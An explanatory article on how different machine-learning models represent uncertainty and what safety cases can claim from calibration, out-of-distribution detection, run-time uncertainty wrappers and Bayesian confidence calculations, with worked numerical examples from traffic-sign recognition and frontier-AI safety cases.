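# How Bayesian models, deep ensembles, reinforcement-learning value functions and language models represent uncertainty, and what a safety case can claim from it

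## Safety cases and the claims they make about uncertainty

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The aerospace, car-making and healthcare industries later adopted them, and since 2024 developers of general-purpose AI models have begun to use them too.

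Many AI systems attach a measure of doubt to their predictions: a probability, the spread between several predictions, or a percentage stated in text. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that produces and tests such measures. A safety case may use them as evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on the kind of model that produced them and on the claim they are meant to support.

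### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its illustrative example is a large general-purpose model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require, and the evidence consists of capability tests and reports from outside experts who tried to break the system. The scope allows for some later improvements to the model, beyond which the developer has to write a new case. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

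Engineers often lay out the argument of a safety case as a tree, with one claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the bottom. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "argument" more narrowly, for the rule that connects a piece of evidence to a claim. For a driverless shuttle on a university campus, the top claim might be that the shuttle is acceptably safe on one fixed route in daylight. The sub-claims might be that its cameras detect pedestrians, that it stops when its vision system is unreliable, and that a remote operator responds in time. The sub-claim about stopping depends on the vision system's own measure of uncertainty.

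A system's confidence score becomes evidence for a safety case only once somebody has measured how the score relates to actual errors. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises the rule in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, that an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on factual, objective data. The score alone does not meet this requirement because it is an output of the system under examination.

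Even then, the evidence can go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice, so a measurement may describe a version that is no longer in use. Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers start their safety cases too late. Engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft engine safe, and testing is only one of many steps. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

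### What a model's doubt can do in the argument

Uncertainty estimates are most commonly used to decide when to hand a decision to a person. A hospital system might issue its own result for clear scans and send doubtful ones to a doctor. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the danger this addresses: people may not question a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, but high uncertainty gives them a chance to intervene. The safety case then needs evidence about both the scans the system keeps and those it passes on, and about whether the doctor does any better than the system on the scans passed on.

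A system can also stop when it is uncertain. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. But stopping can cause other problems. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco robotaxi service after several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets in a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Whatever made those cars stop, a stationary car in traffic is not necessarily safe, so the campus shuttle's safety case would need a separate sub-claim about where and how the shuttle stops.

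The most ambitious use of an uncertainty estimate in a safety case is to support a failure rate, for instance by arguing that a monitor catches a known share of the system's errors. An alarm alone is not enough to support such a rate. *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine-learning components, says that run-time monitors typically signal whether the system has violated a constraint, but do not give a failure probability or the confidence that anyone should have in it.

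### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. Rudner and Toner give the example of a classifier that detects eye disease in retinal images. If the classifier is calibrated, eight in ten of the images it rates as 80% likely to show disease do show it.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

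ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It outputs 90% confidence on 60 of them, and 51 of those (85%) are right. It outputs 60% confidence on the other 40, and 20 of those (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

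The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It doesn't require sorting answers into bins. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. For the same 100 answers, the total is 51 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 18.2, so the Brier score is 0.182. Lower is better for both measures.

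A second model could give the same 100 answers, 71 of them right, with 71% confidence in every one. All its answers would fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE would be zero, better than the first model's. But its confidence would not help identify the 29 wrong answers. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, call this "bucket collapse" and warn that it makes ECE misleadingly low.

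The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5. A model can rank cases perfectly by this measure and still produce scores that are useless as probabilities. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) shows this with scores that are just above one half for every positive case and just below it for every negative one.

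| Confidence on 100 answers, 71 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.07 | 0.182 | 0.70 |
| 71% on every answer | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| 51% on every right answer, 49% on every wrong one | 0.49 | 0.240 | 1.00 |

The Brier score mixes both properties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the standard decomposition: a term that depends only on the data, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for forecasts that differ informatively from the base rate. For the model in the top row, the score is 0.2059 + 0.0055 − 0.0294 = 0.182. The penalty and reward are both zero for the constant forecast, so its score is 0.206. Gros and Devanbu therefore recommend the skill score, the proportional improvement over that constant forecast, which is about 0.12 for the model in the top row. They cite 0.05 as a level that forecasters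 in other fields conventionally find desirable.

Other calibration measures share this weakness with ECE. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that on the earlier measures they examine, replacing all of a model's forecasts with their average never increases the error and often reduces it. In one of their examples, people's true probabilities of an outcome vary between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports every true probability exactly gets an ECE of at least one third when the analyst uses no bins, because each forecast is unique and is compared with a single yes-or-no outcome. A forecaster who gives 50% for everybody gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Their own measure, which splits the forecasts into two bins at a random boundary, gives the best expected score to the true probabilities. A developer whose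 safety case reports only ECE has a reason to move the model's forecasts towards their average, so it would help reviewers to ask for a Brier score and an AUROC as well.

### Unfamiliar inputs

All these figures describe the inputs in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Rudner and Toner's example is a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that then has to drive through a Boston winter. Engineers who plan the move can prepare for snow, but not for changes that nobody foresaw. There is no mathematical guarantee that a calibrated model stays calibrated on inputs that differ meaningfully from its training data.

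A shift can make a classifier's probabilities badly wrong even when every input looks ordinary. Suppose half the patients in a test clinic have the eye disease, and the classifier is well calibrated there. A second clinic uses the same camera, but only one patient in ten has the disease. If diseased eyes look the same in both clinics, and healthy eyes do too, then only about 31% of the scans that the classifier marks as 80% likely to show disease at the second clinic actually do.

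An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an individual input unlike those in the training data. Rudner and Toner describe a program that reads handwritten postcodes and is given a picture of a squashed insect. Its only possible outputs are the digits 0 to 9, and their probabilities must add up to one, so it cannot answer "none of the above". Adding that option does not solve the problem, because developers lack data that represent everything it might cover.

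### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random even given the available inputs (aleatoric uncertainty), or because the model's estimate of the relation between inputs and outcomes may be wrong (epistemic uncertainty).

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses coins to illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, and observing more tosses does not change it. That uncertainty is wholly aleatoric. If the coin's bias is unknown, and every bias from never-heads to always-heads seems equally likely, the chance of heads on the first toss is also 50%, so this probability alone cannot distinguish the two cases. But for the coin of unknown bias, observation improves the estimate, which rises to 75% after eight heads in ten tosses and is almost exactly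 80% after 800 heads in 1,000. By then the epistemic uncertainty is nearly gone, and what remains is the randomness of a coin that lands heads four times in five.

The right response to uncertainty depends on whether it is epistemic or aleatoric. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can look it up in a dictionary. In a safety case, epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect data or consult someone better informed. Aleatoric uncertainty calls for a wider safety margin, since a human expert with the same inputs would face the same randomness.

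The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone with full knowledge of a coin's physical state could predict the toss better than chance, which turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Adding a sensor can have a similar effect, since radar may easily distinguish two kinds of object that look alike to a camera. The definition of aleatoric uncertainty therefore has to include the words "given the available inputs".

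### What each kind of model outputs as doubt

A Bayesian network is a graph of named variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each. Experts may supply the probabilities, or analysts may estimate them from counts in records. Suppose 1% of cars have a brake-fluid leak, and a warning lamp lights in 90% of cars with a leak and 5% of cars without one. When the lamp lights, the probability of a leak is about 15% by Bayes' rule. This posterior probability expresses the network's uncertainty about the leak, a variable that a person can name and check.

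Despite the shared name, a Bayesian neural network (BNN) is different. An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A BNN has a posterior probability distribution over its weights, most of which have no individual meaning. To make a prediction, the program draws many sets of weights, runs the network with each, and averages the results; variation between the runs indicates epistemic uncertainty. Rudner and Toner note that exact calculation is infeasible for modern networks, and that the approximations researchers use instead lose the theoretical guarantee.

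A deep ensemble replaces the distribution over weights with several networks, each trained separately from its own random starting point. It averages their predictions and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The method relies on the networks agreeing on inputs that resemble the training data and disagreeing on others. This often works, but the networks may all give the same wrong answer, in which case the measured uncertainty is low even though the prediction is wrong.

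In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, a value function (or Q-function) estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. This estimate alone does not show uncertainty. A value of 7 may mean a certain reward of 7 or an even chance of 0 or 14, and it may be based on a thousand trials or none. Designers can measure uncertainty by training several value functions and calculating the spread of their estimates, in units of reward. Calibration in the ordinary sense applies most directly when the estimated quantity is a probability of success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) examines this case using the Brier score.

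A language model gives several signals of its uncertainty. It assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, but the probability of one correct answer is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A user can instead sample several answers and check whether they agree in meaning, or ask the model how sure it is and get a verbalized confidence, such as "about 80%". Gillis and Trappenberg judge that these self-reports are easy to obtain but fragile, and that their calibration worsens under distribution shift and under prompts designed to mislead.

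### Four kinds of claim

Any claim a safety case makes about these outputs concerns calibration, detection, separation or a bound, and each type of claim needs its own evidence.

A calibration claim is a claim that a model's confidence matches its accuracy on a stated population of inputs. An example is that the ECE is at most 0.03 on scans from three named hospitals. A larger error on new scans from those hospitals would refute it. Scans from a fourth hospital could not, though they might show that its scope is too narrow for the intended use. A true calibration claim can still mislead. If 90% of the younger patients and 70% of the older ones in an equally mixed group are ill, an 80% forecast for everyone is calibrated for the whole group but too low for the younger patients and too high for the older ones.

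A detection claim states that an uncertainty score flags at least a given share of errors or unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example, a rule that flags every answer below 75% confidence catches 20 of the 29 errors, or 69%, but also flags 20 of the 71 right answers. The claim is false if the share of errors caught in use falls below the stated figure. It is uninformative if it leaves out the false alarms, because a rule that flags everything catches every error. The constant forecast of 71% satisfies a calibration claim but cannot support a useful detection claim, because any threshold flags either all its answers or none. Tests for unfamiliar inputs can only include kinds of unfamiliarity that somebody thought of, so a claim about snow or a new make of scanner can be tested, but a claim about everything unexpected cannot.

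A separation claim asserts that the method correctly divides a model's uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance. It fails if the aleatoric estimate rises with the model's ignorance, or the epistemic estimate rises with the noise. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Estimates that correlate this closely are in practice measuring the same thing. A separation claim also has to state its definition of epistemic uncertainty, because it may otherwise be ambiguous. Suppose a coin must be either two-headed or two-tailed. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum on one definition, because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely,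 but close to its minimum on another, because only two hypotheses remain.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, adds a case in which collecting more of the same training data does not reduce ignorance. All the training data come from one setting, where outcomes are coin flips, but the model must predict the outcome in another setting, where a hidden fact determines it. A single observation from the new setting reveals that fact, while no amount of data from the original setting does. Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can fall to zero while this ignorance remains. For the campus shuttle, another year of summer driving might not reduce its uncertainty about snow at all, and agreement between its networks would not prove that the uncertainty was gone.

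A bound claim asserts that a failure rate or a probability of harm lies below a stated figure, with stated confidence and under stated assumptions. The ceiling of one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is one such figure. Nobody can check a rate that low by waiting for such an event, since only one would be expected in ten million years of operation. A reviewer therefore has to examine the assumptions that the test inputs resemble those in use, that failures are independent, and that the model in service is the one the developer tested. If one of these is false, the figure may still be right, but the safety case no longer gives a reason to believe it.

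## A safety argument that relies on detecting failures at run time

A bound claim is easiest to check when the permitted failure rate is high enough for failures to turn up in an ordinary test. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through such a claim for a program that reads traffic signs. An uncertainty estimator runs alongside the program and marks some of its wrong outputs as doubtful. The car can then slow down, ask the driver to take over, or switch to a simpler program that engineers have already shown to be safe. Because some failures no longer lead to harm, the program's permitted failure rate can be higher.

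### Dividing up the target

In the example, the car has to stop at every stop sign. A safety-related failure occurs when the program receives an image of a stop sign and reports that there is none. If no warning accompanies the failure, it is a safety violation. The requirement limits violations to 0.002 of stop-sign images, or one in 500. Engineers can derive this limit from a target for the whole vehicle function by using fault trees, which trace how failures of parts combine. The program always produces the same output for the same input in the same state, so the probability describes how often the car will meet an image on which the program fails.

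Kläs and colleagues first consider testing alone. The program's intended scope is public streets in Germany. If the car never left that scope, the violation rate would equal the failure rate on German stop signs, and a test could bound it. They ask for 99.99% confidence that this rate is below 0.002. At a rate of 0.002, a test of 100,000 images would produce 200 failures on average, but they allow fewer than 149 because a lucky draw of images could make the program look better than it is.

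But the driver may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test representatively on everything outside the scope, so the argument assumes that the program fails on all of it. Let f be the upper limit on the failure rate that testing supports, and s the probability that the car is outside the scope:

violation rate ≤ f × (1 − s) + s

Kläs and colleagues set s at 0.0005, which a developer would estimate from fleet data and expert judgement. Testing then has to show that f is at most (0.002 − 0.0005) ÷ (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015.

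The uncertainty estimate comes in next. Let d be the share of failures within the scope that it flags. Only the others count as violations:

violation rate ≤ f × (1 − s) × (1 − d) + s

Suppose a test of 100,000 images produces about 200 failures, and the estimate flags 85 of them. That is 42.5%, but with so few failures the lower 99.99% confidence limit is only about 30%, and the argument uses the lower figure. The permitted f rises to 0.0015 ÷ (0.9995 × 0.70), or about 0.0021. (The published formula has 1 − s − d in place of the product, which makes no practical difference at these sizes.)

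A satellite-position check relaxes the requirement further. If half of all use outside the scope takes place abroad, and the check recognises 99% of it, the remaining out-of-scope probability is about 0.00025 and the permitted f is 0.0025. Labelling errors tighten the requirement. In the worst case, every wrongly labelled test image hides a failure, so a 0.1% error rate in the labels lowers the permitted rate by 0.001, which is more than the uncertainty estimate added.

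| What the argument takes into account | Permitted failure rate in testing | The same, if 0.1% of labels are wrong | Failure-free images needed at 95% confidence, with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | about 1,500 |
| Use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | about 2,000 |
| Run-time detection of 30% of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | about 1,430 |
| Satellite-position check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | about 1,200 |

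The formula omits false alarms and counts every flagged failure as harmless, which is true only if the car's response works. A safety case needs separate claims about false alarms and about the car's response.

### What the tests have to show

The last column of the table comes from the probability that n independent test images all pass, which is (1 − f)^n if the true failure rate is f. If all n pass, testers can claim a rate below f with 95% confidence when that probability is at most 0.05, which takes roughly 3 ÷ f images. This gives about 2,000 images for a limit of 0.0015 and 1,430 for 0.0021. At the 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues ask for, the numbers are about 6,140 and 4,380.

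Run-time detection therefore seems to shorten the test by about 570 images. But a test without failures cannot measure the detection rate. The 30% figure rests on about 200 failures, and a program that fails on one image in 500 needs 100,000 images to produce that many. A program with that record would not qualify, because the upper 99.99% limit on its failure rate would be about 0.0026. The numbers illustrate the method and do not describe a system ready for the road. In practice, the relaxation would matter most to a developer whose program cannot reach 0.0015.

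Confidence also shrinks when an argument combines several limits. If testing supports the limits on f and d with 95% confidence each, the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%, and the expert estimate of s comes with no such percentage. Confidence in the whole argument therefore has to be calculated separately.

The number of test images means little unless the images are independent. Suppose 2,000 images come from 200 drives towards a stop sign, ten from each. If the program either recognises the sign in all ten frames or misses it in all ten, the testers have run only 200 independent tests. With no failures, the 95% limit is about 0.015, ten times the limit they wanted to show.

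The test images must also be representative. If drivers meet one stop sign in ten at night, a 2% failure rate at night would add 0.002 to the overall failure rate, which is the whole target. If all the test images show daylight, testing on more daylight images would not reveal this.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper, a method from Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, can provide the run-time estimate. It estimates, without using the model's internals, how likely the current output is to be wrong. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) groups it with conformal prediction as an external method that can offer statistical guarantees.

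A wrapper has two parts. The first deals with input quality. A decision tree uses factors such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens to sort images into groups with similar error rates. Engineers count the errors in each group on images not used in training, and assign the group an upper confidence limit on its error rate. They can also read the tree and check whether its divisions make sense. The second part estimates the probability that the model is outside its scope, for instance by comparing the car's position with the borders of Germany. The wrapper then combines the two results into a single error probability.

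Small groups limit how low an error rate a wrapper can guarantee. With 200 images in a group and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 99.9% confidence is still 3.4%.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested an uncertainty wrapper on photographs of German traffic signs, taken in series as a car approached each sign (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, 2023). They added nine kinds of artificial defect, including haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on weather records and street maps. The sign classifier misclassified 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the frames seen so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame.

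The wrapper gave its lowest error probability, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, in 65.9% of cases, so it separated a large group of fairly safe outputs from the rest. The 0.72% is more than three times the stop-sign target of 0.2%, but the two are not directly comparable because the target covers only missed stop signs, while the 0.72% covers any misclassification.

The experiment also shows that wrongly assuming independence can make risk estimates badly overconfident. Groß and colleagues multiplied the error probabilities of successive frames, which would be correct if the errors were unrelated, but dirt on a lens can spoil every frame. A cautious rule that always used the worst frame's estimate almost never understated the risk, yet its Brier score was worse (0.059 against 0.049, where lower is better). Engineers preparing a safety case would therefore have chosen the more dangerous of these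 two methods if they had compared only Brier scores. The wrapper that took the whole series into account scored 0.036.

These results are limited evidence for a road vehicle. The defects were artificial, and Groß and colleagues left out the scope part because all their images lay within the scope. They calibrated the wrapper on about 110,000 images, but these came from only 392 original series, each altered in 28 ways. Calculating a confidence limit as if every image were a separate trial overstates the confidence.

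### Detecting what lies outside the scope

Kläs and colleagues let the position check lower the out-of-scope figure, but they don't allow this for detectors that learn what familiar images look like. Testers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm because they have plenty of in-scope images, but they can't measure the share of out-of-scope images it catches because they have no representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence.

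Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) shows how much a detection result depends on the choice of outliers. It describes a score that rises towards 1 as a batch of images departs statistically from the training data. In the first trial, ten batches of familiar images, all traffic signs, scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00. In a second trial, familiar batches of everyday photographs scored up to 0.15, but unfamiliar batches of street scenes scored only 0.43 to 0.47. Everyday photographs and street scenes have more in common than traffic signs and house numbers do. A redesigned stop sign would resemble the old one more closely than a house number does, and a single strange sign might barely change the statistics of a batch.

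*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review, describes how such detectors are used throughout a system's life. When engineers specify the system, they should set a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. The detector can then help them find gaps in the training data, and independent testers check the detector before release. In operation, an alarm may start a fallback manoeuvre or alert a person. If a change in the inputs lasts, the engineers revise the model and the safety case.

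The review separates three causes of failure. A Chinese sign is outside the scope of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the scope, but the training data may hold too few pictures of it. A model may also simply fail to learn a sign. Testers can measure how well the last two are detected by collecting images from inside the scope, as Kläs and colleagues do, but they can only choose examples of what lies outside it.

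Good scores on chosen examples are weak evidence that a detector will catch unforeseen ones. Hodge and colleagues warn that a detector may do well on the kinds of outlier it has met and poorly on new kinds, and that results depend heavily on which outliers the testers pick. In one comparison they cite, no scoring method was best across all datasets and models. Test results for detectors built on large pretrained models are also in doubt, because the pretraining data may have included the supposed outliers. More fundamentally, nobody knows how often each kind of unforeseen input will occur, so testers cannot estimate an average detection rate over them.

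Even a high detection rate would not show that a vehicle is safe. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that equate a detector's accuracy with safety, and note that most research does not trace how a component's errors affect the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and fewer give the worst-case time, although an alarm that comes too late is useless to a moving car. An unfamiliar input can also be harmless. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work under a black one, but neural networks often become very uncertain there.

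The safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator, includes such a detector. Borg and colleagues published the case in 2023 and deliberately kept its scope narrow. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress familiar images and rebuild them. A large average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images suggests that the original is unfamiliar. According to Hodge and colleagues, this method is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the familiar range. The braking system's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself, because cancelling the braking after a false alarm can leave a real pedestrian in the car's path, while triggering braking may cause a rear-end collision.

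### What a detector can learn from familiar inputs alone

Detectors trained without outliers also face a mathematical limit, shown in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022). Detection is learnable, in the paper's sense, over a set of possible situations if a single algorithm, given more and more data, approaches the lowest achievable error in every one of them. No algorithm does this over the set of all situations. One obstacle is that the same image may come from inside or outside the scope. The best way to classify it then depends on how common outliers are, and the training data contain no information about that.

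Even if normal inputs and outliers never overlap, the training data may not be enough to tell them apart. If a kind of image is missing from the training data, it might be rare but normal, or it might be an outlier. The training data would look the same in both cases, so any detector has to be wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues prove a result of this sort for detectors of limited complexity. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, they show that when there is no overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reports similar limits when performance is measured by AUROC.

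*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the impossibility remains even without any restriction on complexity. If a share α of inputs are outliers, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where outliers and normal inputs don't overlap. When 10% of inputs are outliers, this limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of a program that accepts every input.

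They also identify conditions under which detection works. If every outlier lies at least a known distance from every normal input, a detector that accepts only inputs closer than that to a training example will never accept an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow. If the normal inputs also fit into a region of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Otherwise the method still works, but nobody can say beforehand how much data it will need.

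The known distance is hard to justify in a safety case. House numbers may well lie far from traffic signs, but a developer would need evidence that no dangerous image lies close to a normal one, including images nobody has thought of. All these impossibility results concern the worst situation in a set. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors perform well because real data and benchmarks are more favourable than that. This is a reason to use the detectors, but it does not provide a detection rate to put in the formula.

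### When the detector and the model fail together

Low sun shining into a camera can make the sign reader and its failure detector fail at the same time. If engineers trained both on the same pictures, both may also fail on cases missing from those pictures. Critics of run-time detection can therefore object that the detector will miss the failures that the safety argument relies on it to catch.

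Kläs and colleagues' method partly answers this objection, because it measures d on the program's actual failures. Suppose a detector flags 90% of blurred images in general but only 30% of those the program gets wrong. The correct value of d is 30%, which already includes the tendency of the detector and the program to fail together, so the permitted tested failure rate stays at 0.0021. Using 90% by mistake would raise it to about 0.015.

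That answer holds only while the mix of failures stays the same. Suppose two thirds of the failures in the test came from blur and one third from signs behind branches, and the detector caught 45% of the blur failures and none of the others, which is 30% overall. If the proportions are reversed on the road, the detector catches only 15% of failures. A program that only just met the relaxed limit then produces violations at a rate of about 0.0023 and misses the target, even though it fails no more often than before.

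A second reply is to make the detector less like the model. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into a model, which are efficient but closely tied to its performance, from separate detectors, which make their own predictions but are less efficient. A separate detector that receives the same camera image still shares the camera's blind spots. The Fraunhofer wrappers have an advantage here because they can use a rain sensor or satellite position, which don't depend on the camera, though neither would reveal a branch in front of a sign.

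The argument avoids the problem outside the scope by assuming that the program always fails there and that learned detectors never help. As a result, the estimated violation rate can't be lower than the out-of-scope probability. If cars spent 0.2% of their use outside the scope and no position check or similar measure reduced that share, even a program that never failed a test would only just meet the target.

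## A Bayesian network that computes confidence in a safety argument

The stop-sign argument gives no single figure for confidence in its conclusion. Several research groups have proposed calculating one with a Bayesian network whose nodes represent claims and pieces of evidence. For example, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses nodes for data suitability, model robustness and test coverage.

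### How the network works

An arrow from one node to another means the second depends directly on the first. Each node's table of conditional probabilities has one row for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The probability of any complete set of values for the nodes is the product of the matching entries, one from each node's table.

Suppose a network has three nodes: whether a component is safe, whether a test of it is valid, and whether the component passes. Arrows run from the first two to the third. Before the test, engineers are 90% confident that the component is safe and 80% confident that the test is valid. A valid test passes nearly all safe components and fails nearly all unsafe ones, while an invalid test passes 80% of components, whether or not they are safe.

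| Component | Test | Probability of this combination | Probability of a pass | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Valid | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.7056 |
| Safe | Invalid | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.1440 |
| Unsafe | Valid | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| Unsafe | Invalid | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.0160 |

The last column adds up to 0.8696, the overall probability of a pass. The two rows with a safe component contribute 0.8496 of this, so a pass raises confidence that the component is safe from 90% to 0.8496 ÷ 0.8696, or 97.7%.

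If the component fails the test, confidence that it is safe drops from 90% to 39%, and confidence that the test is valid drops from 80% to 69%. If the engineers then find that the test was invalid, confidence in the component returns to 90%, because failing an invalid test is not evidence that the component is unsafe. If they instead confirm that the test was valid, confidence in the component drops from 39% to 16%.

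A claim's probability table doubles in size with each true-or-false sub-claim it depends on, so six sub-claims need 64 rows. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a shortcut by Hobbs and Lloyd called "noisy-AND". The analyst gives each sub-claim a weight, which is how far belief in the parent claim drops if that sub-claim alone is false. The analyst also sets the leakage, which is the probability that the parent is false even though every sub-claim is true, so six sub-claims need only seven numbers.

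### From sub-claims to the top claim

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in an argument that a general-purpose AI model could not be misused for serious cyberattacks. They mentioned Bayesian networks as a more flexible option but used two simpler rules from Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In this method, reviewers check an argument's logic and settle objections to it before assigning probabilities.

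Both rules treat a claim as true only if all its sub-claims are true, along with a side-claim stating the conditions under which the step is valid. The product rule also assumes that these parts are independent:

confidence in claim = confidence in side-claim × confidence in sub-claim 1 × … × confidence in sub-claim n

A Bayesian network gives the same answer if no arrows link the parts and the claim's table contains only ones and zeros. The second rule, the "sum of doubts", adds up the doubts about the parts and subtracts the total from 1. The result is a lower limit on confidence that holds however the parts depend on one another.

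In one fragment of the argument, the developer claims that it would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The sub-claims are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and they take the model offline within another. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assign these sub-claims confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and lower them when they include side-claims. The product rule then gives a confidence of about 0.2 for the whole fragment, and the sum of doubts gives 0. For the fragment to reach 0.95, each of its seven assigned probabilities would have to be about 0.993, and the fragment is a small part of a full safety case.

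Dependence between the parts can greatly affect confidence in the whole argument. Suppose an argument needs all six of its parts to be true, and each has a confidence of 0.95. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. If no two parts can be false together, their doubts add up to 0.30 and confidence is 0.70. If the parts can only be false together, because of a single shared mistake, confidence is 0.95. An analyst who doesn't know the dependence can therefore only say that confidence lies between 0.70 and 0.95. In the cyberattack example, some dependence is likely because the same staff and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown.

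Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both penalise thoroughness, because every extra sub-claim with any doubt lowers the result. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they instead choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims support their parent. Their example has three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the sub-claims support the parent claim | Calculation | Confidence |
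|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown (lower limit) | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate third of the concerns | average of the three | 0.85 |
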